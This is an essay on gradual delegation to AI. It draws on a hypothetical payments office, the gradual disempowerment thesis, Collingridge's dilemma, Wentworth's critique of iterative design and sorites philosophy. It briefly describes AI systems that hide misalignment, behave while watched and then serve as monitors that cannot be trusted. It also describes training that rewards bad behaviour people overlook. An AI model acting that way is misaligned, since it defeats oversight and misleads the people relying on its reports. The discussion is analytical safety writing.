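# Is Gradual Delegation to AI a Safeguard or a Trap?

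## Gradual delegation to AI and the dispute about it

Incremental delegation means handing tasks or authority to artificial intelligence (AI) systems in small steps. People commonly adopt new technology this way, seeing how each step goes before taking the next. People who work on the risks of AI disagree about whether this is the safest approach or a way of losing control without ever deciding to. Some of those who fear losing control want limits that nobody may renegotiate along the way. Their critics answer that such limits are arbitrary, expensive and unlikely to last.

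In a hypothetical example, the manager of a six-clerk payments office at a mid-sized company buys an AI system.

1. The system reads incoming invoices and drafts the payments. A clerk checks every draft and releases the money.
2. After three months with hardly an error, the clerks check one draft in ten.
3. The system pays bills under $500 by itself, and a clerk reads through the list the next morning.
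4. The manager raises the ceiling to $5,000, and later to $50,000.
5. When cash runs short, the system decides which suppliers wait for their money.
6. The system picks the suppliers. At first the manager signs the contracts it recommends, and after a year she lets it renew them without her.
7. Two clerks retire and three move to other departments. The company hires no replacements, since there is little left for them to do.
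8. The last clerk leaves. No employee can now do the work unaided.

Nobody decided that the company should be unable to pay its own bills. Each step had a decent reason, usually a good record at the previous step, and the manager could have briefly defended any of them to her board. Steps 7 and 8, which did the most to trap the company, were staffing decisions that hardly looked like decisions about AI.

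This path is plausible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists choosing suppliers, along with hiring and investment, among the decisions that businesses may increasingly give to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar progression for the whole economy, from writing emails to running supply chains too large for any person to manage.

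### Three things that can be gradual

In this debate, "gradual" can describe at least three things: growth in capability (what AI systems can do), transfer of authority (what people let them decide), and visible change (what employees, customers or voters can see happening). Any of these can change gradually while another changes suddenly.

On capability, the main term is continuous takeoff, the view that AI capability rises without sudden jumps, so that each system resembles the one before it. Many people find this reassuring because, as *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues, a new system that is only slightly better than the last is also only slightly better than the older systems that people use to monitor it. A commenter there objected that the way developers build these systems might give all of them aims that differ a little from what people want. A new system that could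 not win by misbehaving might then behave, become a monitor itself, and wait. Eventually, most of the monitors would be untrustworthy.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because in a smooth one developers use each generation of AI to help build the next from early on. An organisation that delegates incrementally and plans to learn between steps needs months to do so, and smooth progress does not guarantee that time.

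Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sharp break in AI progress, has debated at length with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual progress. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky argues that progress may take people by surprise at the time even if it looks continuous in hindsight, once they know which quantity to plot.

An AI system's authority and capability can change at different times. Between steps 3 and 4, the manager may have grown more confident without the payments system improving at all. Conversely, when a vendor replaces the underlying model overnight with a far more capable one, the system can do more with the same permissions. A small gain in capability can also make automation profitable for many firms in the same year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that automation, which used to be incremental, may affect entire sectors at once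 in this way.

Visible change can lag behind both. Throughout steps 7 and 8, suppliers got their money on time and the monthly reports looked excellent.

### Undoing a step, and forbidding one

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo a step. The manager can undo step 3 in an afternoon by changing a setting. Undoing step 8 means recruiting clerks, training them and rebuilding procedures that nobody wrote down, which might take a year. Later steps can also make an earlier one harder to undo, even if nobody changes it. The setting from step 3 still exists after step 8, but using it would stop the company from paying anyone.

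Hendrycks and colleagues describe this at the scale of a society. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, essential infrastructure comes to depend on the automated systems, and shutting those systems down becomes more disruptive until it would cut off people's livelihoods. They compare the systems to power grids, which a country could in principle shut down, but only by causing immense harm.

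A fixed limit, or bright line, is a precise boundary that someone sets in advance and does not reweigh case by case. The $500 ceiling in step 3 was precise, but it was not a fixed limit, because the manager felt free to raise it whenever the record looked good. Examples of fixed limits would be a rule that no payment above $10,000 ever leaves without an employee's signature, and a rule that at least two employees must always be able to run a day's payments by hand. The signature rule would have blocked the later part of step 4 but would not have kept the clerks from leaving. The two-employee rule would have stopped the company at step 7, though it would have let the system pay bills of any size. Choosing a limit therefore takes some theory of where the danger lies, which is part of what critics mean when they call such limits arbitrary.

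### Heaps and frogs

Supporters of fixed limits worry that steps each too small to object to can add up to a loss of control that can't be traced to any single step. This is called the sorites worry, after the Greek word for a heap and the old puzzle about removing a heap's grains one at a time. In the payments office, a critic would have had to choose when to object. An objection at step 2 would have seemed fussy, and by step 8 nobody was left to take the work back. At every step in between, the manager could fairly have replied that the change was small and that the last small change had gone well.

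Gradual delegation to AI is popularly compared to the boiling frog, which leaps out of hot water but stays in slowly warming water until it dies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, uses the phrase "boiling frog scenario" for AI harms that accumulate until an event triggers a collapse.

The boiling-frog story is false of real frogs. *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (Baird, 2012) explains that a frog will try to escape once it is uncomfortably hot, however slowly the water warms, while a frog thrown into boiling water never gets to jump out. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, ran a similar experiment in a dry metal can with a lid the animals could push aside. They warmed young bullfrogs by about 0.3 °C a minute and recorded the body temperature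 at which each one left. Only some severely dehydrated frogs failed to leave. *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a later paper on treefrog embryos, reports that the temperature at which the well-hydrated bullfrogs left did not correlate with the rate of heating. A few nineteenth-century physiologists did report frogs that stayed put during even slower heating, so the story had some basis, but modern biologists reject it.

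The boiling frog analogy is not evidence about companies. Its worse fault is that it treats the whole problem as one of perception, since the frog dies because it fails to notice the danger. The manager of the payments office might notice where things are heading and carry on, because her competitors are doing the same and her costs have to match theirs. The most developed version of the worry about AI rests on that kind of pressure, so it would still apply if everyone noticed what was happening.

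### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI progress could leave people permanently unable to influence the economy, the culture and the states they live in, even if no AI system seeks power and there is no coordinated takeover. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden event, in which one system outmanoeuvres everyone or many systems turn on people together.

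They think these institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people. An economy needs workers, who then spend their pay. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and it needs officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which puts some limit on the harm it can do. If AI systems can fill nearly all of these roles more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people, and people will also lose much of their deliberate control, because a strike has little force when the employer has a machine that does the same job.

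This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with this part of the analysis, and write that people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

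Kulveit and colleagues argue that the problem moves elsewhere if institutions try to restrain each other, for example if the state taxes AI profits and supports people who have lost their wages. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies and provides everyone's income no longer depends on its citizens, while they depend on it entirely. The companies, meanwhile, can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

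Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may be richer than ever, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions, and their prosperity may hide the shift. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. Some people find the milder outcome tolerable, since many landed aristocrats went on living well after losing power in the industrial revolution. But those aristocrats depended on property rights that somebody was able and willing to enforce. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues draw on, have raised the possibility that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights.

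The evidence for the thesis is mostly reasoning about incentives, with some support from history. The nearest real case is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so can listen less to people whose taxes it does not need. Yet rentier states still need human police and civil servants, as did every past tyranny. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people, so the central step is an extrapolation. The thesis also requires AI that outcompetes people in almost every role, a much stronger condition than AI that does one task well, such as paying invoices. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to develop measurements of how far the process has gone, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make.

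### Who holds which position

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a prominent defender of small steps. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, its strategy assumes that a slow, continuous takeoff starting soon is the safest route to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). It also practises iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages to learn from real use before the next release.

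Christiano is the best-known advocate of the view that AI progress will be gradual, but he has also warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society increasingly good at getting whatever it can measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that a slower takeoff calls for less effort on getting every technical detail right beforehand and more on the capacity to steer governments and companies as the new technologies arrive. On this view, small steps help only if someone is able to steer those institutions.

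The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is on the other side, with Kulveit, Hendrycks and their co-authors. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he endorses the thesis and thinks it is understated. He argues that people could lose control even if AI systems don't disobey, misunderstand or collude, and that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years. He also distinguishes the time when people would die from an earlier point of no return, after which there is no plausible way out. If he is right, people have to correct course while daily life still looks normal.

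The economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded. According to Mowshowitz's hostile account, Cowen assumes that people will own the AI systems and therefore control them, and that any real threat would have to come from AIs coordinating with each other. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will choose to let their systems run autonomously because autonomous systems earn more. The payments office gives his argument a little support, because the company owned its system throughout, but by step 8 ownership gave it little practical control.

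Some writers who accept the sorites worry about small steps still doubt that fixed limits, the usual remedy, would work. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on what AI systems may own, but they expect these measures to be mostly "stopgaps", since the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. Mowshowitz asks what good a human overseer does if the overseer understands less than the machine and risks being replaced for slowing things down. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that major powers would halt AI development at a preset danger threshold, because militaries want the dangerous capabilities.

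Two questions remain, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether small steps allow correction, meaning that someone notices a problem while it is small and can still undo it. The second is whether fixed limits work better, given that somebody has to set the limits and keep to them when that means giving up something valuable.

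## The argument that small steps make delegation safer

The idea that small steps allow correction is older than AI, and its best-known early defenders applied it to government. They argued that officials cannot predict what a large reform will do, but can make a small change, look at the result and adjust. Supporters of incremental delegation apply the same reasoning to AI systems.

### From social reform to AI

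The philosopher Karl Popper defended piecemeal social engineering, which means reforming a society through small adjustments instead of redesigning it as a whole. *Piecemeal Social Engineering*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, traces it to his view of knowledge. History depends heavily on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance, so a plan for a whole society rests on predictions that nobody can make. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper's reformer knows how little he knows and goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". Popper also warned against reforms so large that the reformer can't tell which change caused which result. A manager who hands the whole payments office to an AI system and then finds the accounts in disorder has this problem, because the fault could lie in how the system reads invoices,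 when it pays them or whom it buys from.

In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described two ways an official might set inflation policy. The official could rank every value at stake and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Or he could aim mainly at level prices, compare a few familiar options, and judge each by what similar small steps did in the past. Lindblom preferred the second method. Under it, the official expects only partial success and repeats the process endlessly, so he can correct a mistake in the next round.

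Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that Lindblom also relied on the people affected by a policy, who keep objecting and adjusting to one another and so help prevent the worst mistakes. In the payments office, the clerks were well placed to object to a bad decision, but steps 7 and 8 removed them.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, extended the argument to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, or learning from errors and recovering in better shape. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, he thought that a free society learns where the hazards are because very many people take small risks and some of them fail. He called the opposite policy "trial without error". If people may try only what they already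 know to be harmless, they can try hardly anything, and existing dangers remain. For example, clerks also mistype account numbers and fall for forged invoices, so a company that refuses to automate keeps losing money to those mistakes. Wildavsky granted, however, that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies similar reasoning to AI. The company used to expect a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that "discontinuous" world, developers can only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it first withheld its text-writing model GPT-2. It now expects the first artificial general intelligence to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore favours iterative deployment, which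 gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from the use of each system how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Christiano's view of takeoff fits this argument. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, AI would be transforming the economy for years before growth reached its fastest pace, and people would have used weaker systems before they faced the strongest ones.

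The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Methods may improve suddenly, but use spreads over decades because firms have to reorganise their work and be cautious with dangerous tasks. Self-driving cars, for example, improved through a loop in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This loop took over two decades because developers could only expand driving as far as was safe in each round.

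In one of their examples, real use revealed a flaw that testing had missed. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This gave away the answer in the test data but didn't help predict cases that no doctor had yet spotted. Finding the flaw through hospital use supports OpenAI's principle, but it put patients at risk.

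Narayanan and Kapoor find that speed limits are firmest in high-stakes work, where regulators often enforce them. No regulator slowed the payments office, which went from step 1 to step 2 in three months.

### What the argument assumes

These writers differ in what they worry about, but their arguments share a structure:

1. Nobody can foresee all the ways in which handing over a task will go wrong.
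2. If something goes wrong after a small step, the people responsible will notice while the damage is small.
3. They can then repair the damage, or take the task back, before they hand over anything more.
4. What they learn makes the next step safer.

Therefore a series of small steps will do less harm than one large step.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but by itself it recommends nothing in particular. The other premises hold only under five conditions.

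The argument assumes that harm shows soon, because people cannot correct a fault they have not noticed. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and longer for lead and asbestos.

**Each step's harm is bounded.** Noticing an error quickly does little good if the error has already ruined the company. Some environmental policies are trials on the whole planet, and Morone and Woodhouse think waiting for errors is an unpromising way to regulate them.

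**Faults are fixed before the next step.** Suppose the manager takes a new step every three months, and a fault takes nine months to find and fix. By the time she has fixed it, she has taken three more steps, all based on a record that looked better than it was.

**Steps can be undone.** Otherwise the manager learns that she made a mistake and has to live with it.

The argument assumes that lessons from one step carry over to the next. If the next step involves a different kind of task or a different system, a good record so far may be weak evidence of how it will go.

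The British scholar David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, came close to this list. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his account of a decision that is easy to correct: people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, its costs are small, and they can eliminate those costs quickly and cheaply. This covers visible harm, bounded harm and reversibility, but not the pace of later steps or whether lessons apply to them, because Collingridge was describing a single decision and incremental delegation involves a series of them.

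The payments office meets the conditions unevenly.

| Step | Harm shows soon | Harm is bounded | Response outpaces next step | Can be undone | Lessons apply to next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts payments, clerks check all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Clerks check one in ten | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| 3. Pays bills under $500 | Yes | Per bill | Yes | Yes | Partly |
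| 4. Ceiling rises to $50,000 | Yes | Loosely | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Decides who waits for money | No | Partly | Doubtful | Mostly | Partly |
| 6. Picks suppliers, renews contracts | No | By length of contract | Doubtful | When contracts end | No |
| 7. Clerks leave without replacement | No | No | No | Slowly | No |
| 8. Last clerk leaves | No | No | No next step | In about a year | No next step |

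Step 2 is riskier than it looks. Suppose the system gets one draft in a hundred wrong. If the clerks check every draft, they find an error after about 100 drafts and stop the payment. If they check one in ten, they find an error only after about 1,000 drafts, when about nine wrong payments of any size have already gone out. In step 3 the system pays by itself, but no single mistake on those bills can cost $500. Many mistakes in one night could still cost a great deal, so a daily limit would help.

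At step 5 the work changes from copying figures accurately to judging people. A supplier who waits too long for money may charge more next year without ever complaining. The manager can learn almost nothing from a perfect record of paying invoices about whether the system handles this well. She also takes steps 7 and 8 when clerks retire or transfer, rather than when she has learned enough to justify them.

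### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's best-known argument, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later, everyone could see the harm, but changing the car meant changing many other technologies that had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

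Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles that he identified. Rival firms or countries may compete to improve the same design and stop considering alternatives. Experts who have committed themselves to a technology may shield it from criticism. Large systems that need specialised infrastructure may be cheap to run, but they take longer and cost more to correct.

Keeping a trial small does not avoid the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a technology become clear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. The manager could have stayed at step 1 for ten years without learning what happens to a company that has no clerks.

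Collingridge himself recommended continuing to take small steps while working to keep them correctable. He advised people to keep several technical options open, prefer systems made of many small units, and avoid decisions they couldn't make in small steps. On this view, the payments office went wrong by letting its alternative disappear. It could have delegated just as much work if it had also kept people who could do it.

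Keeping this flexibility costs money, as Collingridge acknowledged. The office must pay clerks to spend part of their week practising a job that the system does faster. Croy objects that people as ignorant of the future as Collingridge supposes could not tell whether the flexibility was worth the money. The mistakes ahead may be rare or trivial, and a company in a hurry may reasonably give up some flexibility. Croy therefore drops the assumption of near-total ignorance. The electric car was arguably a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car.

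Croy is right about this, and it weakens the case for small steps a little. Somebody has to predict which steps will be hard to reverse, and much of the appeal of small steps is that they seem to make prediction unnecessary. The prediction is sometimes easy, since the manager need only foresee that the system will one day break down or that its vendor may go bankrupt. It is much harder to predict which uses of a new AI model a whole economy will be unable to give up ten years from now.

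The record of other risky technologies is fairly encouraging. Morone and Woodhouse had assumed that the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power and similar hazards badly, and were surprised to find no catastrophes there up to 1988. Even the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island exposed people within fifty miles, on average, to less than 1% of the radiation they received from background sources in a year. But American regulators had tried to limit the possible damage beforehand, sometimes assumed the worst, and run tests instead of relying only on experience. Morone and Woodhouse also allow that the country may have been lucky, or that some harms had yet to appear.

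### Failures that stay out of sight

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), agrees that trial and error works well in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that it will fail for the AI problems that matter most. The method depends on seeing what goes wrong with a design and fixing it, so it stops working when people can't see the problem.

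Sometimes people's own corrections hide the problem. Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers remove the messages and leave many of the errors. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, has the same flaw, because it rewards bad behaviour that people overlook along with good behaviour. This could happen in the payments office if the vendor retrains the system on every draft that a clerk rejects. The system will make fewer of the mistakes that clerks notice. The recorded error rate, which is the manager's reason for moving to step 2, will then fall even if the other mistakes are as common as ever.

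In other cases people don't know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly and publish the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that became clear only after decades of large-scale use. Institutions deserve part of the blame for that delay. The findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s set a mistaken limit for safe exposure, which Genus and Stirling present as a case of a few experts dominating a field. More independent research might have revealed the harm sooner.

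Wentworth also borrows an argument from Christiano. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because each attempt has a visible result. There is no comparable test of whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. In the slow-rolling catastrophe Christiano warns of, institutions get better at goals such as reducing reported crime than at actually preventing crime, and there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

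A 2025 reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers an extremely careful project. Its AI system is about as capable as a thousand brilliant people and mostly accepts correction, while researchers read its reasoning, set traps for it and study its internal workings. The reply calls building a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail, but disputes Wentworth's certainty that it would. It roughly guesses a 25% chance that a jump in capability ruins the project, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what the researchers want. If those dangers are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

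Wentworth answered that training can select for behaviour that looks right to people, but can't directly select for the thinking behind it. In his experience, people who rely on such indirect evidence usually turn out to be measuring something other than what they intended. The 11% is a guess, and even if correct, it is a poor argument for taking the risk.

Wentworth's argument is weaker for ordinary delegation, where somebody outside the system often notices the harm. An unpaid supplier will complain, for example, however the vendor trained the software. But his argument does apply to losses that no outsider reports, such as clerks forgetting how to do their jobs or the company missing a better supplier. These losses come mostly from the later steps.

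OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new ways of training, and it is cautious about assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems by default. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and it might test those in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. Lessons from the last system are least reliable when the next one is very different, which is also when a developer needs them most. If the payments vendor replaces its model, the manager's three months of clean records describe a system she no longer uses. They still show her which suppliers send confusing invoices, but she would be wise to have the clerks check every draft again for a while.

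## The sorites argument against small steps

The case for small steps relies on judging each step as it comes. The sorites argument is an objection to that. Its simplest version is modeled on the puzzle of the heap, which historians usually trace to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

### The argument written out

Suppose the payments manager raises the system's ceiling by $50 at a time. At step 0 the system pays nothing by itself, and an employee releases every payment. At step 1 it may pay bills of up to $50 that nobody reviews, at step 2 bills of up to $100, and so on to step 1,000, where the ceiling is $50,000. The company hardly ever receives a bigger bill. The argument then goes:

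1. At step 0, employees control the company's payments.
2. For every step n, if employees control the payments at step n, they also control them at step n + 1.
3. Therefore, employees control the payments at step 1,000.

The second line is the tolerance premise, the claim that if a situation is acceptable, one more small step leaves it acceptable. This is hard to deny in any particular case. If employees control the payments when the ceiling is $2,000, they surely don't lose control when it rises to $2,050. But the argument's conclusion is false, because employees decide on almost no payments by step 1,000.

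The first line is true and most philosophers accept the reasoning, so the tolerance premise must be false. There is at least one step at which employees control the payments and after which they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) calls this the line-drawing form of the puzzle. The conclusion is uncomfortable because nobody can say which step it is.

The fact that nobody can point to the moment when the company lost control doesn't show that it never did. That inference assumes that a $50 change in the ceiling is never enough to alter who has control, and the same assumption also works in reverse. Employees don't control the payments at step 1,000, and lowering the ceiling by $50 never seems enough to give control back. It would follow that they don't control the payments at step 0 either, even though they release every one by hand. Since the assumption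 leads both to the conclusion that the manager never loses control and to the conclusion that she never had it, it can't establish either.

The paradox therefore discredits the argument that the next step is fine because the last one was and the two hardly differ. It does not show that small steps end badly, since a manager who stops at step 40 has taken forty small steps and kept control of her payments.

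### The missing boundary

Philosophers mostly agree that the tolerance premise is false but disagree about why it looks true. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth as three of the most popular theories. Each has different implications for someone deciding where to stop.

On the epistemic theory, there is a sharp boundary, but nobody can find it. Employees might control the payments at step 367, when the ceiling is $18,350, but not at step 368. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the theory, argues that knowledge about vague matters needs a margin for error. A person can know that step n is under control only if step n + 1 is under control too. So nobody at step 367 can know that employees still have control, and a manager who believed it would be right by luck. If she goes only as far as she knows is safe, she will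 stop before the boundary. Even the theory's supporters admit it is hard to believe that a word like "control" has an exact cut-off.

Supervaluationists think people have never settled exactly what "control" means. The word has several reasonable precise definitions, and one might put the limit at $10,000 and another at $20,000. Every such definition makes some step the last one under control, so "there is a last step" is true. But the definitions disagree about which step that is, so "this is the last step" is not true of any particular step. Critics find it strange that the first claim can be true when the second never is. On this theory, more investigation will not tell the manager whether $12,000 or $15,000 is the real limit, so she may choose either. She may not choose $49,000, which is too high on any reasonable definition.

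Degree theorists say that a statement can be partly true. "Employees control the payments" might be completely true at step 0, 99.9% true at step 1 and completely false at step 1,000. The claim that one more step changes nothing is then almost completely true each time, but a thousand shortfalls of 0.1% add up to 100%. This suggests that the manager should treat each step as giving up a little control and ask whether the saving is worth it. But it is unclear how she would measure the loss. Control also has several parts, such as how many payments employees review and how quickly they could take the work back, and there may be no correct way to combine them.

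Diana Raffman, a philosopher who has worked on both the heap and its practical versions, offered a more psychological account. People who compare two neighbouring steps side by side rightly give both the same verdict, but they confuse this with a claim about each step considered alone, which is what the argument needs. She also expected that people who change their verdict partway along the series will revise their verdicts on earlier steps too. A manager who decides at $20,000 that the system has too much freedom will probably now think that $19,000 was too much as well, though she approved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that this explains how people talk but doesn't address the logical puzzle. That matters less to a manager, who wants to avoid being misled by how she and her colleagues judge things.

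These theories are about the boundary of a word. Nothing happens to a pile of sand when it stops being a heap. The payments office may also have a hidden threshold, a point unknown in advance beyond which harm becomes large or permanent. For example, below some staffing level, the company might be unable to pay its suppliers by hand before they stopped delivering. The advice to leave a margin still applies, but the board can't pick any reasonable figure, as the supervaluationist permits for a word, because it can't choose where this threshold lies.

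### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) applied the sorites paradox to decisions in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, at a level set by a dial from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high settings are agonising.

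Every week, $10,000 for no noticeable pain looks like an excellent bargain. If he accepts it every week, he finishes with $10 million and pain so severe that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, treats this as an especially clear case of a common predicament, in which one act does insubstantial harm but many such acts do a great deal. Quinn's everyday example was eating, since one more bite never makes anyone look fatter.

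The most direct reply is that at least one of the turns must be a bad bargain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy propose letting the man try the settings in different orders and describe the pain each time. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, some neighbouring settings must get slightly different descriptions. He might call one "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. He has reason to expect a little more pain from that turn even though he can't feel the difference, and on at least one turn the extra pain will outweigh the money.

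Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now. They also think the reply fails for risks. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, each choice to smoke is the same as the last. On their reading, standard theory would then let a person with steady preferences smoke always or never, but not smoke a few and quit, even though quitting after a few seems sensible.

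This objection is less persuasive for a company. Suppose each week of unreviewed payments carries a 0.1% chance of a ruinous fraud. Over 1,000 weeks, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If the weekly saving isn't worth a 0.1% chance of ruin, it isn't worth it in the first week or in the hundredth, even after 99 weeks without fraud.

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should make a plan, such as stopping at setting 25, and keep to it. If he abandons the plan because one more turn looks attractive, he will have the same reason to continue at 26, and he can expect to go on to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect that. A rational person knows the last setting is unbearable and can stop at 26, where he has more money than at 25 and can't feel the difference in pain, so it would be odd to call him irrational for stopping there.

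Their own answer begins with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish a book, so on any given afternoon the writer might reasonably prefer to read the newspaper. But if she does so every time, there will be no book. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. The self-torturer has the project of living relatively free of pain, so he may refuse a turn that would be worth taking by itself, and he must refuse one before it is too late. If somebody offered him a single turn and he knew there would never be another, he should take the money.

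*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) replies that an interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, because less pain is always better, however small the difference. Much of what people mean by control seems to be graded in the same way. The manager doesn't need special permission to refuse a step if she can see that the loss of control outweighs the benefit.

The philosopher Luke Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the standard theory, on which a person should always choose what is best at that moment. He argues that this theory doesn't send the self-torturer to setting 1,000, because the claim that every turn is worth taking is another tolerance premise and is false for the same reason. In his model, each turn adds 5 units of value in money, while the pain grows by about a third each time. His formulas give these values:

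| Setting | Value of money | Cost of pain | Net value | Change from previous setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | +0.7 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 | −0.8 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 | −13.2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 | −19.2 |

The best place to stop is setting 10, and turn 11 is a tiny mistake. Real preferences are less exact, so over a range of settings it will be unclear whether another turn is worth it. Elson thinks the self-torturer should stop somewhere in that range and that it doesn't matter where.

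The self-torturer loses little by stopping one setting too late, but a company may lose a great deal. Elson notes that his rule has exceptions. If one option leaves it unsettled whether a person gets 100 units or 10, and another certainly gives 80, he should take the 80. Likewise, if the manager could lose the ability to pay anyone by going slightly too far, she should stop before the unclear range begins and accept a smaller saving.

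Elson admits that he has not solved the version in which the man truly cannot feel any difference. But Tenenbaum and Raffman agree with him that a sensible person stops well before the end, and that there need not be an exact point where she must stop. They disagree about whether each turn of the dial is the best choice at the time, a question the manager does not have to settle.

### Comparing each step with the start

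The manager has so far judged each step against the one before it. Suppose each $50 rise saves her some time and adds ten minutes to how long the staff would need to take all the payments back by hand. She would be right to think ten minutes hardly matters. But after 300 steps, the extra time comes to 50 hours, more than a working week. She could not have seen this by comparing each step with the last, because the difference was always ten minutes.

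Baseline comparison means judging the present state against a fixed starting point instead of the previous step. Before step 1, the manager could write down how many employees can run a day's payments, how long it takes them, and what share of payments somebody reviews. She could then measure the same things every quarter.

A variant of the self-torturer shows why she should write it down. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a man who forgets the earlier turns, thinks an accident caused his pain and doesn't expect further offers. Each time he accepts, his choice seems reasonable, but he ends up in agony. A new manager who arrives at step 6 is in a similar position, because she never saw the office when people chose the suppliers. The next change will look small and isolated to her.

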